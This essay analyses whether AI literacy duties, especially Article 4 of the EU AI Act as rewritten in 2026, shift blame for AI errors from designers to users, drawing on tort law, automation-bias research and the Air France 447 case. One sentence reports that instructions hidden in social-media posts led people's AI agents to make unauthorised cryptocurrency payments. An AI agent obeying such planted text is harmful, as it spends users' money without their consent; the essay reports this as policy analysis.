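# How AI literacy mandates may shift blame from system designers to users

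## AI literacy duties, and the difference between blame, liability and control

An AI literacy mandate is a rule that requires people who use artificial intelligence to learn what it can do, where it fails and what risks it carries, or requires the organisations they work for to support that learning. Some legislatures have passed such rules, professional bodies expect something similar of their members, and companies that sell AI products include the same expectation in their notices and terms. Hardly anyone objects to users knowing more, but people disagree about whether the expectation makes it easier to fault users for harm they had little power to prevent, and whether it gives the companies that design AI systems less reason to make them safe.

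In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI system that reads doctors' orders and calculates doses of intravenous drugs. A pharmacist who has completed the hospital's AI course approves about two hundred of the system's doses in a shift. The system reads a patient's weight of 120 pounds as 120 kilograms and calculates a dose 2.2 times too high. The approval screen shows the dose but not the weight used to calculate it, and the dose would be ordinary for a heavy adult. The pharmacist approves it, and the patient suffers kidney damage. Afterwards, the hospital shows the same screen to fifty other pharmacists, and forty-eight of them approve the dose too.

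Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault, whether or not the law makes them pay. The pharmacist is easy to blame, having signed the approval and earned a certificate from the course. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. It may fall on someone else, because employers often have to pay for their staff's carelessness. Control is the ability to notice a system's error and prevent the harm in the time available. The pharmacist had almost no control. The developer, meaning the organisation that designed the system and put it on the market, could have displayed the weight or made the software compare it with the patient's chart. The hospital, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work), could have insisted on one of these features before buying the system.

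Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt finer distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separating causing an event, having a duty that comes with one's role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Having a duty does not settle whether a person deserves blame. On their account, the person must also have helped to cause the outcome, been able in practice to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The pharmacist had a duty to check, and the approval was one cause of the injury, but it is much more doubtful that the other conditions were met. A literacy course bears mainly on foresight, since someone who has taken it can hardly claim not to know that AI systems make mistakes. But the pharmacist could know that without knowing that this particular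 dose was wrong.

### How users come to owe an understanding of AI

Some of the expectation comes from statutes that require training, of which Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act is the best known. In the United States, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to artificial intelligence training programs* (2025) requires training for certain employees and officials of state agencies and local governments. In the legislature's analysis of the bill, its sponsor described "AI literacy training" modelled on the cybersecurity course that state employees already take every year. According to County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, the duty covers employees, including part-timers, who use a computer for at least a quarter of their work. Counties must choose a programme certified by the state's Department of Information Resources, and must verify and report that their people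 completed it. Compliance is also a condition of some criminal-justice grants, so the financial risk when an employee skips the course falls on the county, not the employee.

Few laws require private consumers to be AI literate. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 comes closest, but it sets no penalty for citizens who take no interest in AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, citizens "are expected to deepen their understanding of AI", while the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) describes the same article as encouraging them to do so.

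Professional rules, by contrast, place a personal duty on each practitioner. Lawyers, physicians and engineers must work as a competent practitioner would, and that standard covers any tools they use, even if no rule mentions AI. A practitioner who breaches it may face a fine, a malpractice claim or the loss of a licence, which are much more serious consequences than most public employees risk over an annual training course.

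Users learn very little from disclaimers and terms of use, which are written as if readers already know how to act on them. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) gives several examples. OpenAI displays "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" beneath its chatbot. Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, reminds users that the AI is not a real person. Replika, a companion app, warns that AI "is not equipped to give advice". Most consumers encounter the expectation that they know how to use AI only through lines like these.

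### The legal terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone the careless party had a duty to protect. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome adequate safeguards would have been. Forty-eight colleagues making the same mistake would be good evidence in the pharmacist's favour, but not conclusive, because a court can find that a whole profession's habit is careless.

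Strict product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes design defects from failures to warn. A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when built exactly as planned. A failure to warn is the omission of a warning about a risk that would not be obvious to users. In practice, liability for both is less strict than the name suggests, because most American courts now ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits and whether a warning was reasonable, which brings the inquiry back towards negligence. In the hospital case, the missing weight display would be the basis for a design claim, and a manual that never mentioned unit errors would be the basis for a warning claim.

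US law is less settled on whether software is a "product". Many courts have limited product liability to tangible things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), although some have recently allowed claims about software design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court allowed claims about a chatbot's design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed claims about what the chatbot expressed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly lists software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

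Comparative fault divides a loss among the parties in proportion to their fault. It has largely replaced the older rule of contributory negligence, which barred recovery if the injured person was at fault at all. Suppose a user loses $100,000 and a jury finds the user 75 percent at fault and the developer 25 percent. Under the "pure" version described in Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, the user recovers $25,000. Under the "modified" version, which denies recovery to a claimant whose share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent, the user recovers nothing. Much therefore depends on the percentage, and *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) identifies at least two methods of determining it, which give radically different results. This leaves some uncertainty about how much a completed AI course or an ignored disclaimer should count.

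Whether a user's mistake reduces the developer's liability also depends on who was hurt. Under the EU directive, a developer cannot reduce what it owes an injured patient by pointing to the pharmacist's mistake, because the pharmacist is a third party (national law may let the developer recover part of the money from others later). But the developer may owe less if the injured person was at fault. Expecting users to be AI literate therefore affects compensation most when the user is also the victim, as when a chatbot harms the consumer using it. The developer cannot exclude its liability to that person by contract, but courts do consider labelling and instructions when deciding whether the product was defective.

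### The moral crumple zone and automation bias

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of how blame falls on the person closest to a failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's use, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

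One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the story left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated clogged filters.

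Elish also describes a case in which the software and its manufacturer were blamed instead of the operators. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, massively overdosed patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had set off the fault by typing commands quickly, and had then repeated doses because the machine reported that none had gone through. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already done their work, and that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain. If she is right, the pharmacist's reputation might depend partly on how fast the story broke. She says her article is about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expects perceptions to influence official reports and discourage people from using their legal rights. Porter and colleagues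 use the term "liability sink" for the legal counterpart, in which the nearest operator bears the liability, often because that person is the easiest to sue.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and miss its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, overlooking problems the system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, sets out a strict measure of the second form, which counts only the cases where someone first reached the right answer alone and then gave it up for the machine's wrong one. That measure would miss the pharmacist, who never made an independent calculation.

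People do not always show automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited pieceworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. The sample is small, but if the explanation holds, some accountability makes people check better, which is a point in favour of duties on users. Accountability would have done little, however, for a pharmacist whose screen left out a number needed for the check.

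### Why safety engineers put training low on the list

Safety engineers have long ranked protective measures by how much they depend on people behaving well. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, US public-health guidance on workplace hazards, has five levels. Employers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then substitute something safer, then use engineering controls that block it, then administrative controls such as training, and finally protective equipment. The first three levels rank higher because they work without significant human interaction, while the last two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. The hospital's AI course is training, so it belongs on the fourth level. Recording every weight in kilograms would eliminate the confusion of units, and software that refuses to release a dose until the weight matches the chart would be an engineering control.

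*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) borrows a shorter version from international standards. It puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally "information for use", which includes warnings and instructions. American product law also prefers safe design to warnings. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes a comment from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law. Under that comment, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

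Training still has value. The CDC also tells employers to train workers to use the better controls, and accepts the lower levels while those controls are still in development. Under the same comment in the Restatement, adequate warnings are normally enough where no safer design is reasonably available. That condition matters a good deal for AI, because a designer can add a missing weight to a screen in an afternoon, but no designer yet knows how to stop a general-purpose chatbot from ever stating a falsehood.

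### Two views of the user's duty

Maitra and colleagues argue that talk of responsible use lets companies and governments avoid accountability. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a US Senate hearing that the company wants to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". When harm follows, they argue, critics examine the user's conduct rather than the system's capabilities or weak guardrails. A disclaimer leaves users to verify the output, while the product's confident tone discourages them from doing so. They also ask why teenagers can so easily get a companion app that is misleading enough to need a warning. Because public attention is limited, they argue, moral criticism of individuals crowds out political pressure for structural change. The studies they cite for this claim are about climate change, and it is uncertain whether the findings apply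 to AI.

Their position is more moderate than it sounds in summary. They accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing false, AI-generated material, and they do not excuse deliberate misuse. They mostly criticise shaming and disclaimers rather than statutory training, and near the end they mention that AI literacy will not be enough without compensation, recalls and better design. Making an employer pay for training is also different from telling a teenager to be careful, because it puts the burden on an organisation.

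Other researchers raise a similar worry based on the technology itself. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, doubt that literacy and better displays of uncertainty give users enough support for critical reflection, and put more weight on the design of the whole system. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, examines AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Ordinary AI literacy assumes that a person sees an output and judges it before deciding, but an agent may move money or delete records before its owner has seen anything. Nama describes attacks in which instructions hidden in social-media posts caused people's agents to make unauthorised cryptocurrency payments, though the users had done nothing wrong by current standards of literacy. Nama's remedy still includes more literacy, covering delegation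 and oversight, alongside better defaults from engineers.

On the opposing view, users can also prevent harm, and they will take less care if a rule ignores whether they did. Sharkey, who favours product liability for AI, notes that the user's behaviour often contributes to the injury. She applies the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most readily prevent a harm, to manufacturers, but sometimes that party is the user. A lawyer, for example, can look up a citation in a few minutes and knows which ones the court will rely on, while the developer knows neither the case nor the court. In economists' models where both sides can take precautions, relieving either side of all responsibility weakens its reason to take them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes teaching people what to expect from a system among the possible remedies for automation bias.

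Porter and colleagues propose that a duty is appropriate only if the person who bears it can practically carry it out with the abilities and support they have. People on either side could use this test. Their example of a duty that fails it is the expectation that someone in an automated vehicle will take over instantly.

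## The European Union's AI literacy duty, 2024 to 2026

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Most of the Act's heavier obligations concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. But Article 4, the AI literacy mandate, covers developers and deployers of any AI system, including a company whose employees use ChatGPT to translate text or write advertisements. The mandate has applied since 2 February 2025, and EU legislators rewrote it in the summer of 2026.

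Article 4 looks reasonable by Porter and colleagues' test of whether whoever bears a duty can carry it out, because the duty falls on organisations and not on the workers to be taught. An employee who ignores the training has not breached Article 4, and no authority can fine that employee under it. If Article 4 does move blame onto workers, it must do so indirectly, through other rules or through what people infer from a training certificate.

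### The original duty

The first version of the duty required developers and deployers to take steps, "to their best extent", so that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme*, 2025). It also covered anyone else operating AI on an organisation's behalf. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original text, gives contractors, service providers and clients as examples.

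Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers developers, deployers and "affected persons", meaning people on whom the system is used. The training duty in Article 4 is narrower. In hiring, it covers the recruiter but not the rejected applicant, who is an affected person, although the employer must consider applicants when planning the training. The definition is also limited to awareness and informed use, so a person can be AI literate in the legal sense and still have no control over a particular error.

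The Commission's expectations were modest. At a minimum, it expected an organisation to give its people a general understanding of AI, consider whether it was a developer or a deployer, work out what staff needed to know about the risks of its particular systems, and fit the training to what they already knew. It required no test, certificate or AI officer. But it warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and said that employees who write advertisements with ChatGPT should be told about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up.

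### How the wording changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It would have removed companies' literacy duty and left the Commission and member states to encourage them to improve AI literacy. The Council, which represents national governments, kept that approach in its negotiating position of 13 March 2026. Parliament restored companies' duty in a softer form. According to EPRS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a page from the European Parliament's research service, negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

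The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working table from the negotiations, sets the competing drafts side by side. The main differences are these:

| Version of Article 4 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, applied from 2 February 2025 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy |
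| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage developers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council position, March 2026 | Commission and member states | The same, with a reminder that separate training duties apply to high-risk systems |
| Parliament position, March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to "support the improvement" of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
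| Final text, in force from 27 July 2026 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |

The final version therefore adopts Parliament's position on who owes the duty. It also requires the Commission and the member states to help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. It omits the Council's reminder about high-risk systems, but the duties mentioned in that reminder remain law.

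National governments had disagreed. Their comments on a February draft appear in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Germany complained that the original duty had "caused too many uncertainties among businesses". Estonia welcomed more public support for AI literacy but did not want responsibility to shift away from developers and deployers. Slovenia argued that encouragement should not replace "clear and binding obligations", and Belgium wanted the responsibility to be shared. Spain had no objection to the draft.

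The legislators explained the change in recital 8 of the new regulation (recitals are the numbered statements of reasons that precede an EU law's articles). They wrote that stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of developer and deployer, and that such obligations added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. They referred to "data" on the burden but gave no figures. The recital in the Commission's proposal and in the draft of 8 May had also described the general obligation as "ineffective" at achieving its purpose, but the published version does not. That claim may have been premature, since the obligation had been in force for little more than a year and national authorities had not begun to enforce it. The remaining reasons concern the burden on companies and whether the obligations suit them. The recital does not address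 whether workers might take the blame for AI errors.

The new wording changes less in practice than it appears to. The original duty already required only best efforts, and the Commission had said that employers need not measure their staff's knowledge. But if an employee knew almost nothing about a system, that used to be at least some evidence that the employer had fallen short of a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The employer can now answer that it took supportive measures and did not have to guarantee the result.

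But the same sentence also helps the worker. Because the employer need not bring anyone to a specific level of AI literacy, its compliance with Article 4 does not prove that a particular worker was competent. An employer that uses the weaker duty in its defense will find it harder to insist that the course made its staff reliable checkers.

### Missing training as a breach of the duty of care

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) draws the clearest official link between AI literacy and fault. In *AI literacy*, its guidance for organisations, the agency warns that inadequate AI literacy may count as "non-compliance with a duty of care", particularly if harm results. It does not specify whose duty, but it immediately goes on to advise organisations to document their training, so the phrase most naturally refers to the employer's duty.

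Read that way, the guidance moves blame towards the organisation. The Commission similarly considered penalties more likely where there was proof that an incident happened because staff lacked proper training or guidance. If the hospital in the earlier example had made its pharmacists use the dosing system without preparing them, the patient's lawyers could easily have criticised the hospital for it.

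An individual could still face the same accusation under a different rule. A pharmacist has a professional duty of care that does not depend on the AI Act, and a court might decide that a competent pharmacist would not have used a system without understanding it. Article 4 does not rule out that argument, but it may help the pharmacist, who can reply that the law made the hospital responsible for arranging the training.

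How much anyone can recover for a breach of Article 4 itself is also uncertain. According to the Commission, the AI Act creates no right to compensation, so an injured person has to sue under national law. *European Commission Provides Guidance on AI Literacy Requirement* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) reports that an official at a Commission webinar described private claims as theoretically possible, with success likely to depend on how much harm the lack of literacy had caused. Cabral (2025) considers whether the new Product Liability Directive might make such claims easier, but a claimant would still have to connect the missing training to a defect in the product.

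Public enforcement also has a gap. France pointed out in its comments that the Act's article on fines omits some obligations, which could lead people to conclude that breaching them carries no financial penalty. In the original Act, Article 4 was one of the omitted obligations. The Commission replied that member states would set the penalties in national law.

### Training records as the employer's defence

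The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to record the type, content and length of their training and who took part, so that they can prove compliance at any time. The Commission also suggested keeping an internal record. Keeping these records is cheap and sensible for an employer, but it also gives the employer a dated document showing that a worker had been told about the system's risks.

Such a document might matter under German law, for example. Section 831 of the German Civil Code lets an employer avoid liability for harm its employee does to an outsider by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care. Training records are natural evidence of that care. In its comments on the omnibus, Germany similarly wanted a recital on management's general duties in selecting and deploying employees. But an employer that supplied the equipment must also have taken care over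 that, so a hospital that bought a badly designed dosing system could not rely on the training course alone. The defence is also unavailable against anyone who has a contract with the employer, which would include most hospital patients.

The records could matter more in a dispute between an employer and a worker. German labour courts limit what employees owe for mistakes at work. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and usually the full loss for gross negligence. An employer seeking compensation would therefore have reason to argue that ignoring a risk covered in training was gross negligence.

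The strength of that argument should depend on what the training covered and what the worker could see. If the hospital's course had taught pharmacists that the system sometimes confused pounds with kilograms, and the screen had displayed the patient's weight, a pharmacist who approved the dose without checking it would have a weak excuse. If the course had been general, the record would show only that the pharmacist knew AI systems make mistakes. A careful court would see the difference, but a hospital's internal inquiry, or a newspaper with a copy of the training certificate, might not.

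### Oversight roles under Articles 14 and 26

For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives individual workers a more exposed role. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The obligation remains the deployer's, but the deployer fulfils it by choosing particular people, whose names investigators can ask for after an accident.

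Article 14 also requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. If a developer hides a number that a reviewer needs, the reviewer has a good argument that the developer breached Article 14. The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 also help the reviewer, because a worker with two hundred doses to approve in a shift may have had the formal power to reject any of them but no time to use it.

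These protections do not apply yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under EU product-safety law, which would probably include the dosing system. Article 4 is already in force, so for at least another year the AI Act requires employers to support the training of people who work with high-risk systems but does not require developers to make those systems possible to oversee. Other laws partly fill the gap. Medical devices, for example, have their own safety rules. The omnibus also imposed one design duty that applies sooner, a ban from 2 December 2026 on image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against producing non-consensual sexual images.

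The order of the dates probably reflects convenience more than any view about who should be responsible. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow national authorities, and training courses don't depend on either. Whatever the reason, a recruiter who approves a biased ranking in early 2027 may have a training certificate on file, while the developer of the ranking system will not yet have any obligations under Article 14.

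The regulation also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for AI in certain regulated products if other EU law already gives equal or better protection. That power does not cover Article 26. As long as the other law is equivalent, this should not matter much to the overseer.

So far, these ways of shifting blame to the worker are predictions. The Commission expected national authorities to begin enforcing Article 4 only in August 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur cites no decision to support its warning about the duty of care, though a court may already have held a worker's AI training against them.

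### Ben Green's critique

The most thorough case against relying on human overseers predates the AI Act. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies expect. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing.

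Policies on "meaningful" oversight usually require that the person can override the system, understands how it works and avoids relying on it too much. Article 14 of the AI Act has a similar list, and Green cites the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act among these policies. Green reads the research as showing that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, that explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists even after training. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

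Green then argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful because it reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use and shifts accountability from the agency leaders who chose the system to "relatively powerless" front-line staff. One example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required that judges also receive a list of concerns about the software. Green objects that this gave judges contradictory advice, since the court had praised the software's reliability while warning of its errors.

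Green's critique applies only partly to Article 4. He was writing about government algorithms, although he thinks much of the analysis carries over to other settings, and he criticized the duty to oversee rather than the duty to train. Running a course does not give an employer permission to use a bad system. The critique applies much more directly to Articles 14 and 26, which make a human overseer one of the main safeguards.

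### Whether untrained staff would be safer from blame

The natural reply to Green is that workers will use these systems whether or not anyone trains them. If Article 4 were abolished, the pharmacist would still have to sign the approval, but would lose one of their better defences, that the employer neglected its legal duty to prepare staff. Without that duty, an employer could more easily claim that staff should have educated themselves. Untrained workers would also make more of the mistakes that training can prevent, and would be held responsible for them too.

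Estonia and Slovenia came closest to this position in the negotiations when they opposed moving the duty away from companies. Slovenia wanted everyone who works with AI to know the basics of how it works and what its limits are, partly to reduce the risks of using it. Neither government mentioned blame, though, and their arguments would make sense even if workers were never blamed.

The reply seems right about workers who received no training, and it is a good reason to prefer Parliament's version of Article 4 to the Commission's. It is less convincing about workers who took a poor course that taught them only that errors happen. They are easier to blame for the next error because they can no longer say that nobody prepared them, but they are little better able to prevent it. Workers who learn how to spot a specific error, and have the time and information to do so, are better protected and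 can fairly be held to a higher standard.

Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit the justification to public review. An employer could apply the same idea to training by planting known errors in a system's output and checking whether trained staff catch more of them than untrained staff. If they don't, a training certificate should count for very little when blaming staff for errors they missed. Neither version of Article 4 requires such a test.

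## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: highly trained operators and automated aircraft

Airline pilots are among the best-trained users of automation. They study the systems they fly with, practise handling failures in simulators and can lose the right to fly if they fail regular checks. If training alone could give people control over automated systems, pilots would have it. The crashes of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 are therefore a strong test of whether training is enough. Neither type of aircraft used machine learning, but in all three accidents faulty sensor readings disrupted an automated system, and the manufacturer relied on the pilots to cope.

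### The last minutes of Air France 447

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator. At about 2:02 a.m. universal time, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and measure the aircraft's speed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

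The less experienced copilot took the controls and raised the nose instead. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and quickly lost speed, and a stall warning sounded briefly. The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds", read out several failure messages, then noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend. The colleague lowered the nose, but not enough. By 2:10:36 the speed display on the left side was correct again. At 2:10:51 the stall warning returned and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, while the copilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling up.

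The captain came back at about 2:11:42 to find the aircraft falling at some 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised. The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers are designed to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without those readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again, which could suggest that the correct action had caused the problem. At least twice he responded by pulling up. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

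### What the investigators attributed to the crew, the training and the design

The BEA described the crew's first control movements as "abrupt and excessive" and found that the copilots never called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. It could explain the pilot's first pull on the stick as a reaction to surprise, but it could only guess why the pilot kept pulling. The controls worked, and the aircraft responded as it should until it left the conditions in which it could fly normally.

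All three Air France 447 pilots had completed a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season, but it had not prepared them to recognise the failure when it happened in flight. They practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, in a scenario they knew in advance, and the exercise produced none of the many failure messages that appeared during the accident. The copilots had never practised flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and they had met stalls in the simulator only at around 10,000 feet, when they were expecting them.

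The cockpit made it harder for the pilots to recognize what was happening. Several computers had detected that the speed readings were wrong, but the crew received no message about this. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, in messages that quickly replaced one another. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot where to steer, repeatedly disappeared and came back, and may have directed the pilot to keep the nose up during the stall. Neither copilot could easily see what the other was doing with the sidestick.

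The BEA traced part of the problem to certification, the process regulators use to approve an aircraft. Certification assumes a crew of ordinary skill with suitable training, but nobody had defined how to check whether the training was suitable. Airbus, Air France and the regulators all knew that the probes could ice up. Air France had begun replacing them, modifying its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. They all considered the remaining risk under control because there was a procedure for lost airspeed, but they had missed that crews in earlier incidents repeatedly failed to apply it.

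That finding partly supports the worry that duties on users make designers complacent. The procedure did not stop anyone from improving the probes, but it let the manufacturer and the regulators put off asking whether startled pilots could follow it and whether the cockpit gave them enough information to try.

### Why investigators start with human error

The BEA investigates only to improve safety and does not apportion blame. This approach is associated with the safety researchers James Reason and Sidney Dekker, who treat an operator's error as something to be explained. Investigators who follow it ask why the action made sense to the operator at the time. They do so mostly because finding that a dead pilot made a mistake does little to help the next crew, who will have the same cockpit and training.

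Reason recommended a "substitution test", which asks whether other people with the same qualifications would probably have done the same thing. The BEA did something similar when it studied earlier cases of lost airspeed. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none used the emergency manoeuvre. The BEA concluded that other crews could also easily fail to react to the first, brief warning. The case of the forty-eight pharmacists who approved the wrong dose provides the same kind of evidence.

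But the comparison excuses only part of what the crew did. The earlier crews also neglected the procedure, but they stayed close to their flight path and landed safely. The long pull on the stick was much less typical. A critic of the Reason and Dekker approach could fairly object that if every error is only a sign of trouble elsewhere, nobody in a cockpit is ever responsible. The approach is better understood as a rule about when to stop asking why an error happened than as a general excuse.

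Courts and newspapers, by contrast, try to find out who should answer for the deaths. The last human action is easy to blame because it is close in time to the crash and easy to describe, and because hindsight makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. Even the BEA's summary encourages this reading. It lists six events that led to the accident. The first concerns the probes and the other five concern the crew. The explanations for those five, including the poor displays and the gaps in training, appear more than 180 pages later, so a reporter who read only the summary could reasonably have written a story about pilot error.

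### The criminal case against Airbus and Air France

French courts disagreed for years about whether responsibility for the crash extended beyond the crew to Air France and Airbus. A 2014 expert report, requested by Airbus, attributed the crash to an inappropriate reaction by the crew. According to *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Trevidic, 2015), the Paris appeal court annulled the report the next year because of a procedural error. Air France, which was then disputing the causes with Airbus, had requested the annulment. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but in 2021 the appeal court ordered both companies to stand trial for involuntary manslaughter.

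The trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found the companies had committed errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. The trial prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but the public prosecutor's office then appealed.

On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies. It fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to the key points published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The judges explained their findings in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of the companies' faults. They found that Airbus had:

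- chosen a display that did not explain the origin of the failure in its first seconds
- failed to introduce its stall-recovery procedure before the accident
- underrated the seriousness of losing airspeed
- delayed passing on information that airlines needed to train their crews.

The judges found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had learned too little from its crews' encounters with iced probes in 2008 and 2009. They held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly. They rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash.

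The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The appeal judges therefore took an approach close to the investigators', but went further by calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That phrase is understandable as a statement about criminal guilt among the defendants, but as an explanation of the crash it is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings about the crew.

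The court and the regulators also disagree about how serious a loss of airspeed readings is, which is central to the case. Airbus had classed it as a "major" failure, one level below "hazardous". The judges called this negligent, because the higher class would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. But the BEA records that after the accident, test pilots from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, tried multiple blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Test pilots who know what is coming may not be the best judges of how a surprised crew will behave, but Airbus can still point out that the responsible regulator agreed with it.

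In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced that it would appeal its conviction to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law, and stressed that the ruling contradicted the earlier dismissal and acquittal. SNPL, the main French pilots' union, welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) and said that no one could reduce the accident to an isolated human error. The union was a party to the case and has an interest in that conclusion, but the BEA's evidence supports it.

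### How far Elish's reading fits
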